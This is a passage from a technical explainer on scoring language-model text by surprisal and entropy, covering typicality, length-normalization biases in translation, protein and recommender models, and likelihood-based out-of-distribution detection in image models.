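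The theorem doesn't cover text from another source, so the experiments matter more there. Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama to score an article from *Harper's Magazine* and a text by OpenAI's o1 Pro. Both were under-typical, with an average surprisal several standard deviations above the average realized entropy. To support this result, the paper argues by counting that almost all grammatical texts of a given length are under-typical for any one model. But magazine articles are not random draws from all grammatical texts, most of which nobody would ever write, so the argument is weak evidence about real articles.

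When one model generates text and another scores it, the expected surprisal at each step is a cross-entropy, which can be higher or lower than the scoring model's own entropy. A model that always chose the scorer's most probable token would produce over-typical text. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll often found surprisals several standard deviations above the scorer's entropy, even when both models were Gemmas of different sizes. Across 444 comparisons, the cross-entropy averaged 4.13 bits per token and ranged from 0.65 to 8.35, so there is no standard penalty for text written by a different model.

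### What the top-100 shortcut does to the results

To save computing time, Mudireddy and colleagues kept only the 100 most probable tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. This is harmless for the generated texts because the researchers also sampled them from the shortened list, so the theorem applies to the model and its sampling rule together.

For outside texts, the shortcut can distort the comparison. When the actual next token was not among the top 100, the researchers replaced the least probable entry on the list with it. A rare token could therefore add a lot of surprisal, but the entropies at all the other steps did not include the chance of a rare token appearing.

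Suppose, for illustration, that the tokens outside the top 100 have a total probability of 3% and a surprisal of 15 bits each, while the others average 3 bits. A text sampled from Llama's full distribution would then have an average surprisal about 0.36 bits above the entropy computed from the shortened lists. At 1,000 tokens, with λ at 0.063 bits, that is nearly six standard deviations. Llama's own untruncated output could therefore look as under-typical as the magazine article did. The experiment would be more convincing with the full distributions.

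### Over-typical classics

Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* deviated in the other direction. Their average surprisal under Llama was several standard deviations below the average realized entropy, which makes them over-typical. For the *Alice* excerpt, the average realized entropy was 0.11 bits per token, so Llama gave nearly all the probability to a single next token at almost every step. Mudireddy and colleagues conclude that Llama had memorized both passages in training.

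A memorized text is like the most likely sequence of flips from a very biased coin. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.99 at each step, and one alternative the remaining 0.01, the entropy is 0.081 bits per step and the surprisal of the correct token is 0.014 bits. These are the same values as for the coin that lands heads 99% of the time, where the surprisal of a run of 1,000 heads was 3.2 standard deviations below the expected value. The model is also unlikely to reproduce the passage when sampling at random. Its first error would come after about 100 tokens on average, and it would produce 1,000 tokens without an error only about once in 23,000 samples.

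Memorization is a convincing explanation for two famous books that are all over the internet, but most of the evidence for it comes from the tiny entropy rather than the over-typicality. A text is over-typical whenever the model's most probable tokens are correct more often than their probabilities imply. This could also happen with a text that wasn't in the training data if the model underestimates those probabilities. The *Harper's* article appeared in January 2025, after Llama 3.1's release, but it is a poor control because it differs from the two novels in many other ways. An obscure novel from the same period that wasn't in the training data would be a better control.

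### The branching factor

Each text has its own realized entropy, so it is useful to know how large that entropy usually is and what changes it. Yang and colleagues measure it with the branching factor, which is 2 raised to the entropy per token in bits. (They use natural logarithms and powers of e, which give the same number.) The branching factor is the number of equally likely options per step that would give the same uncertainty as the model's output. The horse race with an entropy of 2 bits has a branching factor of 4.

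The formula resembles the one for perplexity, but perplexity is computed for a particular text from any source, while the branching factor describes the model's own output for a given prompt. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues sampled 50 outputs per prompt. They computed the realized entropy of short outputs and, for longer ones, substituted the average surprisal, which requires only the probability of each token the model chose. The theorem justifies this substitution, and in a check with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference between the two averages vanished as the outputs got longer.

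The main experiments tested Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing tasks with restrictions such as banned words, and prompts made of random characters. Further tests on Qwen and OLMo 2 models gave similar results. All of these are open models from 2025 or earlier. The absolute values are lower bounds, because 50 samples miss some of the rare continuations where entropy is high.

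The branching factor usually fell as a text went on, so later tokens were more predictable than earlier ones. It fell even after prompts of random characters, which have no meaning. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped and then declined again, both in base models, which have only learned to continue text, and in models trained further as assistants. The researchers conclude that the decline comes largely from the model conditioning on its own output. They stress that the branching factor tends to fall across many texts but often rises at individual steps.

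An average over the whole text hides this pattern. Yang and colleagues compare a two-token text with two equally likely options at each step to one with four for the first token and only one for the second. Both have four possible outcomes and a branching factor of 2, but in the second text all the uncertainty is at the start. Any fixed expected value per token would therefore be too low for the beginning of a typical output and too high for the end, which complicates comparisons between texts of different lengths.

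**Model.** Alignment tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had the largest effect. It typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, a reduction of 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of an output, the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits to 0.3. In one series of models that Yang and colleagues tested on story writing, it was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after training on example answers, and 2.17 after training on preferences between answers.

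An ordinary answer from an assistant can thus have an average surprisal that would be far too low for a base model. The tokenizer also matters, because a model with longer tokens covers the same text in fewer steps. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against comparing raw branching factors between model families, and instead compare each aligned model with its own base model.

More detailed prompts didn't always make the output more predictable. In the writing tasks, adding restrictions could raise the branching factor, possibly because instructions about what to avoid are harder for models to process. When Yang and colleagues gave a model feedback mid-task that ruined part of its plan, the branching factor at the next step was higher than after feedback that everything was going as expected. This increase was smaller for heavily aligned models.

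Most of these results come from nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and temperature 1, so they describe truncated distributions. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, which tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, describes truncation as the standard remedy for errors that accumulate during generation, though one that reduces diversity. Without truncation, a model will draw more strange tokens. Unexpected content raises the branching factor, so the branching factor could decline less or even increase.

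Temperature also affects the branching factor. On science questions at a temperature of 0.6, it was 1.31 for the base version of Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for the assistant version, so the usual gap between them almost disappeared. Yang and colleagues caution that these values are hard to compare with those at a temperature of 1.

The theorem holds only when text is scored with the same distributions that produced it. Like the power α = 2, a temperature of 0.5 makes the biased coin land heads 90% of the time. Scored with the new probabilities, its sequences have an average surprisal of about 0.47 bits, which equals the new entropy, so they are typical. Scored with the original probabilities, the same sequences average 0.57 bits, below the expected 0.81. A developer who samples at a low temperature but scores at a temperature of 1 would therefore find nearly every long output over-typical, even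 though nothing is wrong with the model or the text.

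## What does dividing by length correct, and what does it leave wrong?

A 20-token message with an average surprisal of 4 bits per token has a total surprisal of 80 bits, while a 500-token page with an average of 3 bits has a total of 1,500 bits. The message is far more natural when judged by total log-likelihood, but the page is more natural when judged by average surprisal. Dividing by length removes a large bias towards short texts, but the average has other biases, some of which favour long texts.

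### Why the total favours short texts

The total log-likelihood of a text y with n tokens is the sum of two terms:

log₂ p(y) = log₂ P(n) + log₂ p(y | n)

P(n) is the probability that a text from the model has exactly n tokens. The second term depends on the content, since p(y | n) is the probability of this particular text among all the model's texts of length n.

Suppose that a text in the three-word language ends with probability 0.1 after each word, and that its words are typical. A five-word text then has 3.9 bits of surprisal from its length and 4.6 bits from its content. A 50-word text has 10.8 bits from its length and 46.1 from its content. The two totals differ by about 48 bits, of which more than 41 come from the content.

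Content accounts for even more of the total in ordinary text. If a model produced every length from 1 to 1,000 tokens equally often, the length term would be about 10 bits for any text, out of 1,500 bits for the page. Long texts therefore have low totals mainly because there are so many of them, which is unrelated to whether any one of them is natural.

Length alone may still make an answer unusual, as when a yes-or-no question gets a 500-token reply. Calculating P(n), the probability that an answer has n tokens, would require a sum over every text of that length, but a developer can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting their tokens. The developer can then score length and content separately, whereas dividing the total by n blends them.

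### The empty translation

The bias first caused trouble in machine translation, where systems search for a probable output instead of sampling one. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that widening the beam made translations worse, even though it lets the search consider more candidates. When they widened the beam of a Russian-to-English system from 10 to 1,000, its BLEU score, an automatic measure from 0 to 100 of overlap with a human translation, fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The output was less than a third as long as the human translations, and 37.3% of the sentences were empty.

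Murray and Chiang explain this by pointing out that a translation's probability can't fall any further once it has ended, so every longer translation has to stay more probable than the empty one to beat it. In their example, the correct translation is "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", which the system splits into 12 tokens. The empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, or 14.6 bits of surprisal if the logarithm is natural. To beat it, the 12 tokens and the end marker can have at most 1.1 bits each on average. The correct translation had already reached the 14.6-bit limit by the third step.

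On the same assumption about the logarithm, the empty translation's log-probability of −10.1 corresponds to about one chance in 24,000, so sampling from the model would almost never produce it. But the rest of the probability is split among a huge number of non-empty translations, and even the best of them may each have less than that. To avoid the problem, the model would have to give the end marker an even lower probability at the first step, making its surprisal as high as the total surprisal of a sentence the model hasn't produced yet.

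A beam search can miss the most probable output, so Murray and Chiang's experiment couldn't show how often the empty translation was the mode. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) settled the question by running an exact search, the kind Yoshida and colleagues later used, on 2,169 English sentences from a standard news test. The system translated them into German.

| Search method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
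|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The ordinary methods produced usable translations only because they often failed to find the most probable one. In three other systems, the empty translation was the most probable one for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences, and the system that translated best had the lowest figure. This happened most often with long inputs, and almost always with those of more than 40 tokens.

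Ruling out empty translations didn't remove the bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still only 30% to 50% as long. Exact search did work when they set the length to that of the human translation, scoring 37.9 against 37.0 for ordinary beam search on the same sentences. This test covered only the 48.3% of sentences for which exact search finished in reasonable time, and these were probably easier than average. Even so, the result fits the split into length and content, because the most probable content was good once the length was right.

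Later studies found the same bias. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) extended exact search to list the most probable translations in order. In one English-to-German example, the empty translation ranked first, the sixth and ninth were also much too short, and the best translation ranked tenth. In 2023, Yoshida and colleagues still found that the most probable output was empty for many inputs. These studies all used models that are now old and small, but the arithmetic behind the bias applies to any model that gives the end marker some probability at every step.

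### When the total is the right score

The total needs no correction when two models score the same string. The length is the same for both, so it can't favour either of them. The comparison is called a likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is the difference between the two totals:

log₂ [p_A(y) / p_B(y)] = log₂ p_A(y) − log₂ p_B(y)

Of the two earlier models of the three-word language, the one that makes "red" most likely gives "red red red red blue" a probability of 0.041, and the one that makes all three words equally likely gives it 0.0041, so the likelihood ratio is about 10. If someone had chosen one of the two models by tossing a fair coin and sampled this text from it, the odds would be about ten to one in favor of the first model.

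Dividing by length would be a mistake when judging which of two models produced a text, because evidence accumulates with each token. Suppose the text's surprisal is 0.1 bits per token lower under model A than under model B. Over 10 tokens this adds up to 1 bit, so the text is twice as probable under A, which is weak evidence that A produced it. Over 500 tokens it adds up to 50 bits, a ratio of about 10¹⁵. The average difference is 0.1 bits per token in both cases, so it doesn't show that the longer text gives much stronger evidence.

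The comparison also works for models with different tokenizers. If one model splits the string into 400 tokens and the other into 500, their totals still refer to the same string, but their per-token averages are not comparable because the totals are divided by different counts. A model can produce a string through several different token sequences, and the usual total counts only the standard one, but the difference is normally small.

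A likelihood ratio shows which of two models explains a text better, not whether the text is natural. Gibberish can be very improbable under both models and still be much more probable under one than the other, so the choice of the second model matters. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognize DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, but the likelihood under a model of known bacteria depended heavily on general statistics, such as how often the letters G and C occur. To cancel these out, they trained a second, "background" model on the same DNA with random letters changed, so that it learned the general statistics and little else. The ratio of the two likelihoods separated familiar from unfamiliar DNA better than the first model's likelihood did.

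The DNA sequences in that experiment all had the same length. Ranking strings of different lengths by their likelihood ratios makes length matter again, because a small advantage per token adds up to more in a longer string.

Protein researchers use "likelihood ratio" for a different comparison, in which one model scores two strings. A protein language model treats each amino acid, or residue, in a protein's chain as a token. Truong and Bepler (2025), in *Understanding protein function with a multimodal retrieval-augmented foundation model*, introduce such a model, PoET-2, and use it to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. The score is the log-likelihood of the mutated protein minus that of the normal one. The totals are comparable when the mutation replaces one residue with another, because both strings have the same length, but length biases the comparison again when the mutation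 inserts or deletes residues.

### Dividing by length, or by a power of length

Dividing by n turns the total into an average. This fixes the problem of the empty translation, because the end marker's 14.6 bits are divided by a length of 1, and 14.6 bits is a very poor average. When Stahlberg and Byrne repeated their exact search with this correction, on the sentences for which the slower search finished, the BLEU score rose from 27.2 to 36.4 and the translations had roughly the right length. Ordinary beam search without the correction still scored higher, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that dividing by length helps the search find translations of the right length but does not fix the model's underlying faults.

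Researchers still use the average log-probability per token. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) measure how varied a model's ideas are. At each step of a task, they sample ten possible next steps, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups. Each group's weight depends on the probabilities of its texts, for which they use this average.

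Suppose two ideas have the same average surprisal of 2 bits per token, but one takes 5 tokens to express and the other takes 20. Their total surprisals are 10 and 40 bits, so weighting them by total probability gives the short idea about a billion times the weight of the long one. The entropy is then almost zero, as if there were only one idea. Dividing each total surprisal by length gives both ideas a weight of 2⁻², and the entropy is 1 bit. This is sensible for a measure of variety, but the weights are no longer the probabilities of the texts.

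Google's translation system of 2016 used a compromise between the total and the average. Murray and Chiang give its formula, in which the total log-likelihood of a translation with m tokens is divided by

(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α

With α = 0, the divisor is 1 and the score is the total. With α = 1, the score is close to an average, up to a constant factor. The added 5 weakens the correction for very short outputs. When α = 1, going from one token to two raises the divisor by a sixth, whereas dividing by m alone would double it.

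Any α well below 1 leaves part of the length bias. Total surprisal grows roughly in proportion to length. If two texts have the same average surprisal, dividing by n^α therefore leaves a score proportional to n^(1−α), which still grows with length. For the message and the page, Google's formula ranks the page first only if α is above about 0.98. A smaller α can work well in translation, where the candidates for one sentence have similar lengths and developers can tune α on examples, but it is a poor choice for comparing a message with a page.

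### Subtracting the expected value

Another approach is to estimate how much surprisal a text of a given length should have and subtract it. The simplest version assumes a constant amount per token. Murray and Chiang tested this as a "word reward", which adds a fixed bonus γ to the log-likelihood for every token. They tuned γ on about a thousand sentences, raising it when the translations were too short and lowering it when they were too long.

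In the Russian-to-English system with a beam of 1,000, the reward raised the BLEU score from 3.7 to 25.7, and division by length raised it to 25.3. Division did slightly better than the reward from German to English. Both corrections removed most of the damage from wide beams, but the best reward varied a lot. With a beam of 10, it was 1.20 from French to English and 0.35 from English to French, and it usually changed with beam width. The reward is tuned to make a particular search produce the right length, so it doesn't necessarily equal the surprisal of an ordinary token.

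Truong and Bepler estimated the constant from data instead. They calculated PoET-2's log-likelihoods for a sample of random protein families and found that these fell roughly in a straight line with length, by 1.96 per residue (about 2.8 bits, if the logarithms are natural). The corrected score adds this amount back:

adjusted log-likelihood = log-likelihood + 1.96 × length

Deleting ten residues should raise the uncorrected log-likelihood by 19.6 just by shortening the protein. The correction cancels this increase, leaving any effect the deletion has on how plausible the rest of the protein is.

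Truong and Bepler attribute the bias towards short proteins to the way such models are trained. Training penalizes errors one token at a time, so giving some probability to an early end marker adds little to the loss as long as that probability is low compared with the alternatives. This resembles the budget problem in translation, but the slope of −1.96 mostly reflects the more basic fact that each residue has some surprisal and a longer protein has more residues.

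On laboratory measurements of how insertions and deletions affect proteins, the correction improved PoET-2's predictions, and its constant of 1.96 was close to the best value in hindsight, 2.1. On data about which mutations cause disease, the same correction made the predictions slightly worse. A smaller correction did help there, with the best constant between 0.90 and 1.20, depending on the version of the benchmark.

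One likely reason is that Truong and Bepler measured the slope across different proteins and applied it to variants of the same protein. That slope gives the average change in log-likelihood per residue, but the residues that a mutation adds or removes may be much easier or harder to predict than average. Length also explained only about 75% of the variance in log-likelihood, so correcting for it only roughly halved the standard deviation. Truong and Bepler suggest that factors specific to each protein family might explain more of the variance.

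A constant slope also has to be very accurate for long texts. For the message and the page, the corrections give these results, where a lower number means a more natural text:

| Correction to the surprisal | Message (20 tokens) | Page (500 tokens) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 1,500 | Message |
| Divide by length | 4 | 3 | Page |
| Google's formula, α = 0.6 | 34 | 105 | Message |
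| Subtract 3 bits per token | 20 | 0 | Page |
| Subtract 2.9 bits per token | 22 | 50 | Message |

Changing the expected value from 3 bits to 2.9 reverses the ranking, because an error of 0.1 bits per token adds up to 50 bits over a page.

Chance variation also depends on length, and neither correction allows for it. Suppose ordinary text averages 3 bits per token and a single token's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 bits. The standard deviation of the average is then 0.45 bits for a 20-token message and 0.09 bits for a 500-token page. A filter that flags every average above 4 bits will flag about one in 80 ordinary messages but almost no ordinary pages. The message in the example would be only mildly unusual. Subtraction reverses the problem, because the total varies more in longer texts. A fixed cut-off on the difference would flag ordinary pages more often than ordinary messages.

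### Texts that should have different averages

Even if averages were perfectly stable, the same average surprisal could be normal for one kind of text and unusual for another. The earlier model writes stories at 3 bits per token and contracts at 1 bit. A contract that averages 2 bits has twice the usual surprisal, perhaps because someone has inserted strange clauses, but judged by average surprisal it still looks more natural than any ordinary story.

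Subtracting an expected value that depends only on length doesn't help, because ordinary stories and contracts of the same length have different expected values. With a constant 2 bits per token, an ordinary 500-token story comes out 500 bits too high and an ordinary contract of the same length comes out 500 bits too low.

Surprisal also changes within a text. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) measured this with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, by sampling 100 answers to each of 1,500 problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The first few tokens were easy to predict because many answers opened with stock phrases such as "To solve this problem". After about the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by roughly 0.15 for every 10 tokens, consistent with the decline of the branching factor. Within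 sentences, it rose by 0.08 for every 5 tokens after the previous full stop or similar mark.

This drift gives longer texts better averages. Suppose the surprisal is 3 for each of the first 20 tokens, in the same units as the measurements, and then falls by 0.015 per token. An answer that stops after 50 tokens has an average of 2.86, and one that continues to 100 tokens has an average of 2.51. The longer answer looks more natural even though its first 50 tokens are exactly as predictable as the shorter one's. (The fall must level off eventually, because surprisal can't go below zero.)

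Shi and colleagues corrected for the drift by slightly reducing each token's probability according to its position in the text and in its sentence. With ten answers per question, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 67.85% to 68.64%. Adding a cap on the credit for very confident tokens raised it to 68.76%. These gains are small, perhaps partly because the correction is small. With the paper's recommended settings, the position adjustment lowers the log-probability by only 0.01 over 10 tokens, less than a tenth of the drift it is meant to remove. The experiment also measured correctness rather than naturalness, so a full correction might matter more for a naturalness score than these figures suggest.

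### Tokens that are almost certain

Many near-certain tokens in a text lower its average surprisal per token. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LBR*, found a clear case in recommender systems. These systems give a language model a list of products a customer has bought and have it generate the title of the next one. A prefix tree, which records every title in the catalogue token by token, restricts the model to real products. At some points in a title the tree allows many next tokens, and at others it allows only one.

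A two-token title might have a surprisal of 4 bits per token. An eight-token title might have 5 bits for each of its first two tokens and 0.1 bits for each of the other six, because only one product fits after the first two. The totals are 8 and 10.6 bits, so the short title is about six times as probable. Dividing by length gives averages of 4 and 1.3 bits, which ranks the long title well ahead. Its advantage comes entirely from the six tokens that complete a title the first two had already determined.

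Li and colleagues observed both biases in Amazon data. They sorted products by title length into five groups, each accounting for an equal share of the actual purchases in the test data. The system recommended too many products with short titles when it used no correction, and too many with long titles when it used ordinary length normalization.

Their remedy measures length in information instead of tokens. If the catalogue allows V valid tokens at some step, that step counts as log₂ V bits, the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to choose among them. With μₖ for this number at step k, the score of a title is

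(μ₁ log p₁ + … + μₙ log pₙ) / (μ₁ + … + μₙ)

where pₖ is the model's probability for the token at step k. A step with only one valid token has μ = 0 and drops out. In the example, suppose that both titles have 1,024 valid options at the first token and 16 at the second. Those steps count as 10 and 4 bits. The scores are then −4 for the short title and −5 for the long one, so the short title is ahead again.

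Li and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2-3B on toys, office products and books. They used a standard ranking measure, NDCG@5, which is higher when the product the customer chose next appears near the top of five recommendations.

| Version of the system | Toys | Office products | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.0195 | 0.0224 | 0.0098 |
| Without information-based length | 0.0130 | 0.0124 | 0.0073 |
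| Without either of its two corrections | 0.0123 | 0.0105 | 0.0062 |

The other correction, which adjusts how much attention the model gives to products with long titles in the customer's history, made little difference. The information-based length improved the results by 34% to 81%. All the scores are low because guessing a customer's exact next purchase among thousands of products is hard.

The method depends on having a catalogue. In free text, the model can choose from its whole vocabulary at every step, so every step would have the same weight (15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens) and the formula would reduce to the plain average. Some tokens would still be nearly certain, such as those in the second half of a long name or a familiar quotation, but the number of permitted tokens wouldn't reveal them. The model's entropy at each step would be a better measure of how much choice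 there was.

### Tokens, words or bytes

The tokenizer creates many of these near-certain tokens because it splits rare words into pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict from the first. In Murray and Chiang's translation example, "Olympic" becomes "Olymp" and "ic", and "rowing" becomes "row" and "ing". The sentence has 9 words but 12 tokens, so its average depends on whether the developer divides by words or tokens.

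The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose the sentence about rowing has a total surprisal of 36 bits, and another sentence, made of common one-token words, has 35.

| Sentence | Total (bits) | Per token | Per word | Per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing | 36 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| She said that he was at home and we were not | 35 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.80 |

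The first sentence looks more natural when we divide by tokens or bytes, and the second looks more natural when we divide by words, even though the model and its predictions are the same in each case.

The number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokenizer, so if two models score the same collection of texts, their surprisals per byte are comparable even if one model uses longer tokens. But bytes are a poor unit for comparing languages. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian letter takes two and most Chinese characters take three. A Russian sentence with the same number of letters and the same total surprisal as an English one would have only about half as many bits per byte. Words are hard to count in Chinese and some other languages, which don't put spaces between them.

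Whether the end marker counts as a token matters for short texts. The earlier average of 3 bits for "I want English food" counts it, while dividing the same total by the four words alone gives 3.75 bits. For a page of 500 tokens, the difference is negligible. A cut-off for average surprisal is therefore meaningful only with a stated unit, tokenizer and rule for counting the end marker.

### Why a loop still comes first

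The most serious problem with using average surprisal to score naturalness is that a lower average always counts as more natural, and none of these choices changes that. The repetitive beam-search text in the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues would rank well ahead of human writing.

The total has the same fault among texts of equal length, but dividing by length makes it worse in one respect. Adding a token can never lower a text's total surprisal, but it lowers the average whenever the token's surprisal is below the average so far. Suppose a text opens with 20 tokens at 3 bits each and then repeats one phrase at 0.1 bits per token. After 50 tokens, the total is 63 bits and the average is 1.26. After 500 tokens, the total has risen to 108 bits but the average has dropped to 0.22, so the text scores as more natural the longer it repeats.

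Human ratings suggest that the problem isn't limited to extreme cases. In *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) had people rate stories and news summaries that two models from 2019 generated by several methods. The worst-rated texts tended to have much lower total surprisal than random samples from the same model. This pattern remained after the researchers divided by length, so it wasn't just because short texts have low totals. They didn't examine loops separately, so the low-surprisal texts may include merely dull texts as well as loops.

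Subtracting an expected value makes a loop look even better if lower scores still count as better. At an expected 3 bits per token, a 500-token loop should have 1,500 bits of surprisal but has only 108. The difference is −1,392 bits, and it falls further below zero with every repetition, whereas an ordinary page would have a difference near zero. The subtraction therefore measures exactly what is wrong with the loop, its abnormally low surprisal, but a one-sided score rewards it.

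## How does a typicality score work?

A typicality score compares a text's surprisal with the expected amount and treats a difference in either direction as unusual. Both a repetitive loop, which has too little surprisal, and gibberish, which has too much, therefore score badly. A developer building such a score has to decide how to set the expected value and how large a difference is acceptable.

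Write A for a text's average surprisal, sₜ and hₜ for the surprisal and entropy at step t, and H̄ for the average realized entropy. Four versions of the score are then:

- Fixed reference: |A − A₀|, where A₀ is the average surprisal of a collection of reference texts
- Standardized score: z = (A − H̄) / λ, where λ is the standard deviation that the model's own distributions imply for the difference
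- Rank: r = (1 + k) / (K + 1), where k is the number of samples, out of K from the same prompt and of the same length, whose average surprisal is no higher than A
- Local typicality: the largest |sₜ − hₜ| in the text, which has to stay below a chosen margin

### Matching the sampling settings

Before sampling from a model, developers usually lower the temperature or truncate the distribution by removing improbable tokens. To test whether a text is a plausible output of such a system, they have to score it with the adjusted probabilities. At each step, the scoring program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature, turns them into probabilities, removes the tokens that the truncation rule excludes and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then calculates the surprisal and the entropy from these rescaled probabilities.

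Skipping this step makes ordinary low-temperature output look over-typical. In the earlier biased coin example, when the coin is tossed at a temperature of 0.5 but scored with its original probabilities, the standardized score averages −3 after only 75 tosses.

Truncation gives excluded tokens zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal, so a text that contains one can't have come from the system at those settings. A page of human writing is likely to contain at least one such token, so the developer needs the full distribution to compare human texts with each other.

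### A fixed reference value

To set a fixed reference, the developer uses the reference model to measure the average surprisal per token, A₀, of a collection of ordinary texts. A new text's score is the distance between its average and A₀. If A₀ is 3 bits, an ordinary 500-token page that averages 3 bits scores 0, and the earlier 500-token loop, which averages 0.22 bits, scores 2.78.

The cut-off should depend on length, because the averages of short texts vary more. One way to set it is to take ordinary texts that weren't used to compute A₀, cut them to the length of the new text, and find the distance that 99% of them stay within. The reference texts also have to be the same kind as the new text, since a value measured on stories would make nearly every contract look atypical. This version takes little computation because it needs only the probability of each token that occurs in the text,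 not the whole distribution at each step.

### House numbers among the photographs

The best-known test of a fixed reference used images. Generative image models can calculate a likelihood for any image, so developers hoped to recognize unfamiliar images by their low likelihoods. This failed badly with Glow, an OpenAI model. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, Glow assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to its training images.

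Yet the images that Glow generated never looked like house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) proposed that the house numbers were like a run of all heads, with a high likelihood but outside the typical set. It described a similar case in which a model of clothing images gave its highest likelihood to an entirely black image but never generated one.

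Their test takes a batch of m images and measures how far its average is from the entropy H:

|−(log p(x₁) + … + log p(xₘ)) / m − H|

The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p over the training images.
2. Set aside 5,000 other images from the same source. Draw 50 batches of m images from them at random, with replacement, and calculate each batch's distance from H.
3. Set the threshold at the distance that 99% of these batches don't exceed.
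4. Flag a new batch if its distance is above the threshold.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap. With only 50 batches, the threshold is close to the largest distance among them, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that using more batches made little difference.

They tested Glow and two other kinds of model. PixelCNN generates an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model generates tokens, and a variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an image from a short numerical code. Besides the photographs and house numbers, they used ImageNet (varied photographs), FashionMNIST (clothing), MNIST (handwritten digits) and NotMNIST (letters). The table gives the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged.

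| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
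| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| VAE | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test raised false alarms on 0% to 5% of batches of new images from the training source. It therefore solved the house-number problem, but only with several images at a time; with two images per batch, it missed more than half of the house-number batches. A standard t-test, which also looks for a difference in either direction, did about as well on the same two-image batches, catching 44%, so the method's success didn't depend on the bootstrap.

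PixelCNN gave letters almost the same range of likelihoods as clothing, so no test based on likelihood alone could tell them apart. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more categories, even with 150 images per batch. The test did worst with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. The average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the reference value than that of new faces, so any threshold that flagged the CIFAR images would also have flagged the faces.

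The results also depended on how H was estimated. Entropy is defined as the average of −log p over the model's own samples, but Nalisnick and colleagues found that averaging over the training images worked as well or better in every comparison except one. When they used model samples, the test with Glow detected none of the letters, even in batches of 25, compared with 100% when they used training images. They attribute this mostly to the wider spread of likelihoods among the model's samples, and expect better models to narrow the gap. The successful test therefore measured distance from real data, so it belongs with the fixed references, even though they describe it as a test of the model's typical set.

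A monitor that judges one output at a time can't average over a batch. Longer outputs partly make up for this, because their surprisal is averaged over many tokens.

### Typicality or model error?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue that nobody collecting photographs of animals and vehicles would expect to find a house number among them, however many they collected. If so, the true probability of a house number is zero, and a model that assigns it a higher likelihood than a photograph of an animal or vehicle is wrong. Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can test this assumption.

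The error can be very small. Suppose there are a million possible photographs, all equally probable, and 10,000 house numbers with a true probability of zero. A model moves 1% of the probability from the photographs to the house numbers, spread evenly. Each house number now has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly higher than each photograph's 0.99 in a million, but 99% of the model's samples are still photographs. With only 100 house numbers, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough, and the model would almost never generate one. A model can therefore generate excellent samples and still assign the highest probabilities to unfamiliar images.

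Zhang and colleagues also argue that the typicality explanation has odd consequences. If house numbers were possible draws from the distribution of photographs, no test could separate the two perfectly, and a wrong model might do better than a perfect one. They showed the second point by treating one Glow model as the truth and training another on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fit the data worse but was better at picking out celebrity faces as unfamiliar. Given a random pair of images, one familiar and one not, it ranked them correctly 98% of the time, compared with 96% for the true model.

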